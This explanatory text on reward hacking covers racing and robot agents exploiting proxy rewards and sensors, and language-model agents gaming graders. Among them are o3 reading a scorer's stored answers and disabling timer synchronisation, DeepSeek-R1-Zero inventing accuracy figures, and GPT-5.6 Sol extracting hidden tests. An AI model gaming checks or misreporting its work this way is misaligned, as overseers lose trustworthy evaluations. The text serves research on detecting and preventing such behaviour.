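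Shaping rewards can give the agent a new incentive when episodes stop early. If training cuts off every attempt after 100 steps and γ is 1, the shaping rewards add up to Φ(*s*₁₀₀) − Φ(*s*₀). The agent can get more reward by finishing close to the goal, even if the original reward gives nothing for being close. Setting the potential Φ to zero wherever an episode ends removes this incentive.

A crash penalty is different because the designer adds it to change the best policy, so the designer cannot use the theorem to choose its weight.

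### Corner-cutting in Gran Turismo

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's agent for racing in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, needed both a progress reward and penalties of this kind. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum. The main term is the distance the car has gained along the track's centre line since the agent's last decision, a tenth of a second earlier. At 300 kilometres an hour, that is about 8.3 metres.

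The game locates the car by the nearest point on the centre line, so a car that drives across the grass inside a bend can gain more "progress" than the distance it drives. Suppose a bend is 200 metres long and takes ten seconds at a safe speed, while crossing the grass takes one second. A car that cuts the corner earns 200 points in that second, then another 450 by driving along the next straight at 50 metres a second for the remaining nine seconds. A car that follows the bend earns only 200 points in the same ten seconds.

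To reduce this incentive, Wurman and colleagues gave no progress reward while the car was off the course. In the example, this removes the 200 points for crossing the grass but leaves the 450 for reaching the straight early, so cutting the corner still pays. They therefore added a penalty for going off course:

$$R_{\text{off}} = -\,\Delta t_{\text{off}} \times v^2$$

Here Δ*t*<sub>off</sub> is the time spent off course since the last observation, and *v* is the speed in kilometres an hour. Before weighting, the penalty for a tenth of a second off course is 1,000 points at 100 kilometres an hour and 4,000 at 200. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars drive much faster and corners are particularly easy to cut, squaring the speed produced very large values, so the researchers used the unsquared speed. They also doubled the penalty at the difficult first and final chicanes.

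Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) shows that, without the penalty for leaving the course, the agent drove a faster lap at Sarthe by ignoring the track limits. Under the game's rules, it would have lost 28 seconds for this. On another track, Lago Maggiore, removing the penalty made the agent slower and much more likely to leave the course. Whether omitting the penalty makes cheating faster therefore depends on the track.

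The agent also failed to learn to race from the progress reward. Behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and keep collecting points for progress, since trying to pass risked a collision that would reduce its reward. Wurman and colleagues added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Because the two are equal, an agent cannot accumulate reward by repeatedly passing a car and letting it back in front, the way the bicycle agent did by riding in circles.

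### Too timid or too aggressive

Collisions were harder to price. Racing stewards, the sport's referees, tolerate some contact and judge blame by its context, but the game told the agent only that two cars had touched. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to write the penalty:

| Collision penalty | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
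| A charge for every collision, in early tests | To brake near other cars and sometimes give way |
| A very large charge for every collision | To pull over, let the others pass and then drive alone |
| A charge only when hand-written rules blamed the agent | To hit opponents in ways that the rules did not cover |
| A small charge for every collision, with larger ones for serious cases | To compete closely with fewer fouls |

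The agent that pulled over resembles the parked car in the earlier example. Sony trained it to make the effect of a large penalty obvious and never intended to race it.

Penalizing the agent only for collisions it was to blame for seemed closer to the true objective than also penalizing it for other drivers' mistakes. The team had too few labelled collisions to train a model that assigned blame, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards, but every version left a loophole. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, the agents pushed opponents out of the way in an internal test against skilled players, who warned that stewards would disqualify drivers for this.

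The final reward included a small penalty for any contact and a further penalty for rear-end collisions. The rear-end penalty was proportional to the square of the difference in speed, so it was four times as large when the agent closed at 40 kilometres an hour as at 20. At Sarthe, the agent was also penalized for collisions that it had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

Penalizing any collision had made earlier agents timid. According to Sony AI, this no longer happened because the agent had become better at driving near other cars and trained against better opponents. This agrees with the parked-car calculation. If a driver's unavoidable crash risk falls by a factor of ten, the penalty can be ten times higher before driving stops being worthwhile. A penalty weight that suits one stage of training may therefore be wrong at another.

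The choice of training opponents changed how the agents behaved, even when the reward stayed the same. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had not learned to handle other styles of racing. Agents trained against aggressive cars learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away. Sony eventually chose a mixture of opponents by hand.

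In the July race, four copies of the agent lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision penalties and a warning, while the human team received one penalty. After further changes to the training, the network and the reward, the agents won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the last race, they still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

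Wurman and colleagues also removed parts of the collision penalty from the October version and retrained it. The new agents were much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike. This is unusually good evidence about a reward, because the researchers changed one part at a time and people who knew the true objective judged the result. Most of the problem would not have shown up in lap times or team scores.

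GamesBeat's *The breakthrough AI racing agent GT Sophy debuts for Gran Turismo 7* reports that the agent later appeared in a commercial game. The corner-cutting and ramming described above occurred in training runs and internal tests, so they are not evidence that customers encountered the same faults.

### When the speed is a program's

A program's running time is an appealing reward because a clock can measure it and a test can check the program's output. Wang and colleagues warn that such automatic checks are objective but narrow, since they reward the final answer regardless of how the model reached it. Attempts to write faster code for graphics chips have exposed faults in both the timing and the tests.

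*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model by reinforcement learning to write GPU code, with the measured speed-up as the reward. The timer tracked only the GPU's main queue of work. The model learned to write programs that moved the calculation to other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. If a calculation takes ten milliseconds but the program moves it to another queue in half a millisecond, the apparent speed-up is 20. The researchers found this trick in 82 of 250 programs and corrected the timer to wait for every queue.

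The first version of the paper claimed an average speed-up of 17.7 times. A later version gives an average of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. Faults of this kind can distort an average much more than a median. If 82 of 250 programs falsely appeared to be 50 times faster and the rest really were 1.5 times faster, the average would be 17.4, but the median would still be 1.5.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into a similar problem without reinforcement learning. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to propose programs and kept the best performers. In February 2025, the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers soon found that one program listed as 150 times faster was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check, and withdrew its claims. Selecting programs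 by a faulty score was enough to cause the failure, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 policies.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a model that interfered with the timer directly. METR had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3's code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. Interfering with the timer is reward tampering by the definition used here, whereas the CUDA-L1 programs only moved work to where the timer did not measure it. METR was testing a finished model, so the score was not used to train o3 further.

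*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether such behaviour is linked to earlier training. Its tests measure whether a model games a check, not how fast its code runs. In one, a programming problem comes with a test that expects a wrong answer, so the model can pass every test only by writing code it should recognise as incorrect. It may also decline to submit anything.

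They compared four pairs of openly available models, each made up of an earlier model and a version trained further to reason, using reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later version gamed the checks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding tests and by 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to have a chance to cheat. Much of the training had used mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, which might explain why the coding results changed most.

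Benchmark designers have begun to close the loopholes in speed tests. Later in 2025, Sakana's researchers published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests each program under varied conditions so that code tailored to one set of inputs is less likely to pass. Varying the inputs makes it harder to reuse a stored answer, but it would not expose work hidden from the timer. Preventing that requires a timer that the program cannot alter and that stops only when all the work is done.

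## How do agents satisfy a sensor instead of the task?

A lap time or a running time is close to what the designer wants to know. A robot or a building controller seldom has such a direct measure. Its reward depends on sensor readings, which in turn depend on the state of the world:

$$s \;\longrightarrow\; x = h(s) \;\longrightarrow\; r = f(x)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world, *h* is the sensor that turns it into a reading *x*, and *f* is the program that turns the reading into a reward *r*. Training uses only *r*, so it reinforces any behavior that produces a reading with a high reward.

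Suppose an agent controls the heating in an office and earns a point for every minute in which a wall thermometer reads 21°C. If the thermometer hangs above a radiator, the agent can earn its points by warming that corner while people at their desks stay cold. The thermometer is accurate, but it doesn't measure whether those people are warm. If the agent also controls a desk lamp, it can shine the lamp on the thermometer and leave the heating off, which produces a reading that normally goes with a warm room. An agent with access to the building's computer could write 21 into the record. That would interfere with the calculation of the reward, as o3 did when it disabled part of METR's timer.

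The fixes also differ. Moving the thermometer to the desks solves the radiator problem, and a second thermometer on another wall would reveal the lamp's effect, but only restricting access to the record prevents the agent from falsifying it. Falsifying the record is clearly reward tampering. Using the lamp is a borderline case, because the thermometer still correctly measures the air around it and the agent has changed only that air.

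### The robots in the usual stories

Many tasks have no suitable sensor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgement instead. A person picked the better of two short clips of the agent, and a reward model trained on those choices supplied the reward. InstructGPT was later trained with a reward model based on human choices too. According to OpenAI's post about the 2017 work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

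The post is also the first-hand source for a widely retold failure. In one of the simulated tasks, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

A flat image contains little information about depth. A gripper 90 centimetres from the camera looks only 11 per cent larger than it would around an object 100 centimetres away. People approved of clips that looked like a grasp, and training made the behaviour in those clips more likely. The agent could therefore "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without intending to. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth, but the reward still came from their judgments of the clips.

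In the other well-documented case, the fault was in the reward calculation, and no sensor was deceived. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Random movements almost never achieve this, so they added shaping rewards, including 0.25 for a grasp. Their program counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, because they reasoned that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. During reward design, one agent flipped the brick over instead of picking it up. Popov and colleagues explain only that the program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

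DeepMind later identified that point as the brick's underside, which rises when the brick turns over. Its summary suggests that the reward grew with height, but the paper lists a fixed reward for passing a threshold. A reward that grew with height would have given the agent a reason to lift the brick after flipping it, while the fixed reward gave it none once the flipped brick passed the threshold.

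The designers had measured the wrong thing, and a more accurate measurement would not have helped because the simulator already gave the brick's exact position. They later eliminated the intermediate rewards by starting training attempts at random points along successful ones, which let the agent learn from a reward given only for stacked bricks. Popov and colleagues note that a physical arm may need extra instruments to locate the bricks, and these would introduce measurement errors that the simulation did not have.

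In one anecdote, as it is usually told, a hobbyist connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors. The machine learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The story appears to go back to a single social-media post from 2018, with no published experiment behind it. The event is unconfirmed, but the set-up is feasible. *RoombaNet*, a web page at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a small computer that rides on a Roomba, and its author used it to control the machine with a neural network. The reward would also encourage reversing, because it penalises only bumps at the front.

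The office robot that avoids seeing mess is a thought experiment, although summaries sometimes list it among real events. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, introduced it to illustrate several kinds of accident. They suggested that a robot rewarded for finding no mess might disable its vision or cover the mess with something opaque.

### When deceiving the sensor is cheaper

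Suppose the robot in the thought experiment earns 10 points when its camera shows a clean floor. If it sweeps up spilt coffee grounds, it loses 4 points for time and energy, and the camera always shows a clean floor. If it slides a rug over them, it loses 1 point, and the camera shows a clean floor nine times out of ten. The robot therefore averages 6 points by sweeping and 8 by using the rug.

More generally, let *R* be the reward for a good reading. Doing the task costs *c*<sub>task</sub> and produces a good reading with probability *p*<sub>task</sub>, and deceiving the sensor has a cost and a probability of its own. Deception pays if

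$$c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{deceive}} > R\,(p_{\text{task}} - p_{\text{deceive}})$$

The left side is what the agent saves by skipping the work, and the right side is the reward it risks. With these numbers, the robot saves 3 points and risks a tenth of the reward, so sweeping becomes the better plan once the reward exceeds 30. If the rug worked every time, raising the reward would never make sweeping the better plan.

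Now suppose the designers put a scale under the robot's dustbin and give the reward only if the camera shows a clean floor and the bin has become heavier. The robot can make the bin heavier with soil from a plant pot, which loses it another 1.5 points and works nine times out of ten.

| Plan | Cost | Average gain, camera only | Average gain, camera and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep up the grounds | 4 | 6 | 6 |
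| Cover them with the rug | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| Cover them and fill the bin with soil | 2.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 |

The scale makes sweeping the best plan, though by only 0.4 points. Covering the grounds with the rug doesn't change the bin's weight, so the robot has to fool the scale separately, which lowers the net reward for hiding the grounds. A second camera beside the first would add almost nothing, since the rug would hide the grounds from both.

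An extra sensor can also reduce the reward for good work. If the scale fails to register the grounds one time in ten, sweeping earns only 5 points, and fooling both sensors becomes the better plan again. The designers would then have to raise the reward to about 17 points to make sweeping worthwhile.

### Why more of the same readings do not help

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent that could deceive its sensors completely. They based it on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and gave it a "delusion box" that let it change its own inputs as it liked. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the effect as

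$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

Here *ř* is the reward before any interference, *d*<sub>s</sub> is the distortion in state *s*, and *r* is the reward the agent receives. If the agent has altered its reward sensor to always read 1, then *d*<sub>s</sub>(*ř*) is 1 whatever happens outside the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent values only the rewards it receives, so it would use the box to write its own inputs and give itself the maximum reward. Ring and Orseau concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, it would then behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because only damage to its own code could reduce that reward. They also considered agents built to reach a goal, to predict their inputs or to gain knowledge, and found that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected. It has no use for the box because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it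 has written itself.

Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, favours defining what the agent values in terms of its model of the world instead of its inputs. Such an agent would gain nothing from a false reading if its model predicted that the room would stay dirty. The approach requires an accurate model. Hibbard illustrates an inaccurate one with a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to use it on their hair.

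Most agents cannot rewrite all their inputs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study the less extreme case in which the observed reward is wrong in some states:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" distinguishes the true reward, *Ṙ*, from the observed reward, *R̂*, which is the true reward after the corruption *C*<sub>s</sub> in state *s*. In the paper's thought experiment, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. The model also covers misspecified rewards. For example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners has a corrupt state in the lagoon, where the observed reward is high but the true reward is zero.

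Random noise averages out over many readings, but this kind of error doesn't, because the robot receives the maximum reward every time it returns to the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that no method of learning from the observed reward can solve the problem without some assumption about where the errors are. Their proof pairs each possible world with another in which every true reward *x* becomes 1 − *x*, and changes the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same.

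For instance, a robot might observe a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0.2 in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. The table compares a world in which the sensor is right everywhere with its mirror image.

| Where the robot spends 100 steps | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | 100 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 20 | 80 |
| Half in each | 60 | 40 |

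The robot receives the same readings in both worlds, so it cannot learn from further training which one it is in. Each row adds up to 100, so whatever the robot gains in one world it loses in the other. If it chooses the shower, it may fall 80 points short of the best plan. Dividing its time equally limits the shortfall to 40, and no other plan does better in both worlds. More generally, the theorem shows that every policy has a worst-case shortfall at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

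Few designers would take seriously a world in which the sensor is wrong everywhere, so Everitt and colleagues add assumptions that favor the agent. They assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that many states have a high true reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, they construct problems in which the agent earns almost nothing. If 100 states might be corrupt and at most two of them are, the agent's long-run shortfall can still be 0.99 per step, where 1 is the highest possible reward.

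This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward and tries to maximise the true one. The agent still has to settle on the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there contradicts the high reward. These are worst cases, chosen so that the agent prefers the corrupt state. But optimisation makes that preference more likely than chance would, as in regressional Goodhart.

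### When richer data do help

The robot can learn the shower's reward only by standing in the shower, where its sensor is faulty. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do better if it can learn about one state while in another, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning. For example, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be free of corruption or from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. More than 2*q* readings guarantee a correct majority. If at most one state is corrupt, for example, at least two of three readings are correct. Two readings are enough if they agree, because both would have to be corrupt for the result to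 be wrong. If they disagree, the agent knows that one is wrong but not which.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if no reward is corrupt. An agent can learn from watching a supervisor act, but this teaches it about states that are easy to reach, which may be too few. Careful human evaluations are more promising, because the agent can receive them in a laboratory where its designers have checked the sensors. Stories about human behaviour could also work in principle, since they can describe any situation and the agent could hear them almost anywhere.

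The theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. A supervisor who consistently misjudges showers would give the same wrong answer in every room, and a majority vote would select that answer. The guarantee may also take many steps to hold. In a world with ten states, two actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the proof gives an upper limit of about 20 million steps for an agent that explores at random. An agent that explores more sensibly should need far fewer.

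In a simulation, researchers can directly measure the gap between the reward an agent earns and the behaviour they want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) provides a set of test environments for this, each with a performance function that the agent never receives. Operators of a real building have no such function, so they have to check one instrument's readings against another's.

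### Cooling plants with faulty sensors

These examples are often retold, but they provide little evidence about physical machines. The gripper and the brick were simulated, the cleaning robot was fictional, and the vacuum cleaner is an anecdote. The live trials of BCOOLER, the agent that saved energy at two commercial cooling sites, provide better evidence, although they were not designed to study reward hacking.

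BCOOLER, the cooling controller described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), used 50 measurements recorded every five minutes. Some sensors had stuck at one value, some jumped suddenly, and some gave physically implausible readings. Others drifted gradually, and recalibrating them shifted their readings abruptly. The engineers could see the drift by comparing the temperature of the water leaving a chiller with that of the water in the common supply pipe, since the two should be about the same when only that chiller is running.

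Luo and colleagues recalculated some of the bad values from other measurements and dropped the rest from the training data. During operation, automatic checks caught many faults, and recent readings filled short gaps. Other faults were found only through close monitoring, or after the building's own system had taken control back from the agent. That system took over automatically when the agent broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, and an operator then had to switch the agent back on.

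BCOOLER also learned to use a mismatch between two thermometers. The water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), and the agent sometimes tried to keep it as warm as that limit allowed. A thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main pipe, so setting the chiller to 45°F produced a main-pipe reading of only 43°F. The agent set the chiller to 47°F instead, which brought the main-pipe reading to exactly 45°F.

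Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for a miscalibrated sensor, which is right if the main thermometer is accurate. If the chiller's thermometer was the accurate one, the water was at 47°F, which is over the limit. The agent would have behaved the same way in either case, because the constraint used only the main thermometer's reading. Everitt and colleagues' model includes this situation, in which two sources disagree, and a third thermometer would help settle which is right. An agent that operates right at a limit also leaves no margin for sensor error, so if the main thermometer reads 2°F too low, the water is 2°F too warm.

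Sensor errors are common in buildings. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) cites an estimate that sensor bias and long-term drift contribute more than 25 per cent of the faults in the units that regulate airflow to rooms. It proposes using neural networks to choose a plausible temperature when readings are abnormal, and passing that value to the reinforcement-learning controller.

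BCOOLER's reward also measured only part of the building's energy use. It included the chiller plant, which cools the water, but not the fans that blow air through the rest of the building. Warmer water can make those fans work harder, and the extra energy they use may offset part of the saving at the plant.

The agent had little opportunity to go further. It could adjust only 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running, and none of them gave it access to a meter or the program that calculated the reward. The building's safety checks could also change an action before it reached the equipment. The trials therefore show that a learning agent can find and use a sensor's offset in a physical plant, but provide little evidence about what an agent with more freedom would do.

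Rawat treats the trials as field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Luo and colleagues say BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one that cooled Google's data centres. But Rawat does not count the data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control.

For robots, the concern is now rewards that a vision model calculates from camera images. The model replaces human evaluators but still has the camera's limited view, so a gripper between the camera and an object could still earn the reward for a grasp. The 2017 simulation shows how that could happen, but not how often physical robots exploit the vision models now in use. A load sensor in the robot's wrist would provide an independent check, because a hovering gripper carries no extra weight.

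## Do more capable agents exploit their rewards more, and does the habit spread?

An agent that controls 12 settings in a cooling plant has few ways to exploit its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested what happens when an agent becomes more capable but its faulty reward stays the same. They trained agents in four simulations on nine deliberately misspecified proxy rewards, then scored the agents by the true reward, which the agents never received.

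Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies into three kinds. Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for the hard acceleration that raises carbon emissions. Ontological misspecification uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. Scope misspecification measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

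| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
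| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | No account of political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Medical risk replaces the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controls a few cars, and the others follow a standard model of human driving. In the COVID simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. Riverraid is an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. In the glucose simulation, the agent sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose every five minutes.

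The categories are not always clear-cut. Ignoring political cost seems closer to omitting an attribute, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, than to measuring the same idea differently.

### The car that never merges

In the clearest case, agents control cars that have to join a busy highway from a slip road. The true objective includes short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that highway traffic didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped cars never finished their journeys.

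When the proxy is average speed, a car can score better by stopping than by merging. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, and letting one more car in slows everyone to 27. If the car merges, all 21 cars average 27. If it stops, 20 cars travel at 30 and one at zero, for an average of about 28.6. With these speeds, stopping scores better whenever more than nine cars are on the highway for each one waiting.

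Average journey time leads to the opposite conclusion, that merging is better. If the car merges, everyone takes 100 seconds to travel 2,700 metres. If it stops, the others take 90 seconds, but once the stopped car has waited ten minutes, the average for all the cars is about 114 seconds and still rising.

Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merge properly, and extrapolating from those results would have given little warning of what a larger network would do.

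In the COVID simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers count this as a failure because restrictions imposed before people can see much illness may cause unrest. If the true reward had left out politics, the same policy would have been an improvement.

How to judge the glucose result also depends on whose costs are counted. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit covers the cost of about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, which matters to a patient who struggles to afford insulin.

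Greater ability did not cause this harm when the Riverraid agent was rewarded for surviving without shooting. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and collected more points as they passed checkpoints. However, some agents earned a high proxy reward through a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

### What small simulated agents can show

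The researchers varied the number of adjustable weights in the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied three other things, because a larger network does not always make a more capable agent.

In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks had not produced this pattern. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the COVID simulation, more random testing gave the agent a less noisy view of infections, but the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward again stayed about the same. The last two results fit the idea of exploitation less well, because the more capable agents earned little or no extra proxy reward.

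The proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated in most cases, even in trained agents that hacked the reward. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. Checking for a positive correlation would therefore have missed several of the failures.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same situations. They measured how often a detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A detector that averaged the differences scored 89 per cent on one traffic task but only 45 per cent on the COVID task. One that used the range of the differences scored 88 per cent on COVID but 57 per cent on another traffic task. Each task included only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough.

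The experiments show that extra capacity can turn a tolerable proxy into a harmful one, sometimes abruptly. Five failures in nine should not be read as the failure rate in products, because the researchers chose the proxies. The networks were also tiny by current standards; the trusted policy in the average-speed task had a single hidden layer of four units. And the agents learned everything from the proxy, whereas a language model begins reinforcement learning already knowing a good deal about what people want.

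### How often do language-model agents exploit their tasks?

The May 2026 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, which linked reinforcement learning to more gaming in four pairs of models, also compared leading commercial models in eight invented settings, five of which involved no coding. For instance, a customer-service agent could share its rating link mainly with friendly customers, and a sales agent could reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. Every model exploited its task at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

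Longer reasoning had a weaker effect than the earlier training. All the models tested exploited their tasks more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but in three of six cases the margins of error overlapped. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with no reasoning, so longer reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

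*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) used longer tasks that agents could complete honestly, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model. The tasks also contained shortcuts that ordinary test systems often leave open. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a grader file that contained the answers and copied them in two steps. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of a trained model.

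Thaman tested 13 models. The harder versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits or extra checks, but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
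| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Ability alone does not explain these rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, yet only o3 exploited the standard tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a run can count as both correct and exploitative, as the log search did.

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the difference. Thaman cautions that their later training also differed in other ways.

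Models also tended to exploit more on harder tasks. None of the 13 had a lower exploit rate on them, although the increases for the two Claude models that started at zero were too small to be statistically significant on their own. When Thaman chained steps together, exploitation rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check itself. A model that behaves well on easy tasks may therefore still cheat when honest work becomes long or uncertain.

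The environment also made a large difference. When Thaman restricted access to files and protected the grading process, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of tasks completed barely changed. Such benchmarks therefore measure, in large part, how easy they make it to cheat.

This helps to explain the much higher figure in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted known shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks. Seven leading agents hacked the reward in 57.1 per cent of runs, according to the benchmark's judge. Prompts about keeping the results valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and the agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. The highest rate for any model in Thaman's comparison was 22.3 per cent, on the harder tasks, but the two benchmarks used different tasks and offered different opportunities for hacking, so the gap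 is not evidence of a trend.

### When cheating hides what a model can do

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

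METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
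|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The results vary so widely because the longest tasks determine where the success rate falls to half. Suppose a model honestly solves almost every task of up to eight hours and cheats on most of the longer ones. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops below half soon after eight hours. If it counts as success, the rate stays above half throughout the test, and the point where it falls to half has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the longest task. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks.

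METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure may understate that ability, since the model might have been able to solve the same tasks without cheating. The rate of cheating can also depend on how the instructions are worded. OpenAI had the right to review the published summary, though METR states that this did not change its conclusions.

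### Do newer models exploit less?

Some newer models do exploit their tasks less. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an exploit rate of 3.9 per cent, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had rates of zero. OpenAI's models are less reassuring, since GPT-5.6 Sol was newer than the models METR caught cheating in 2025.

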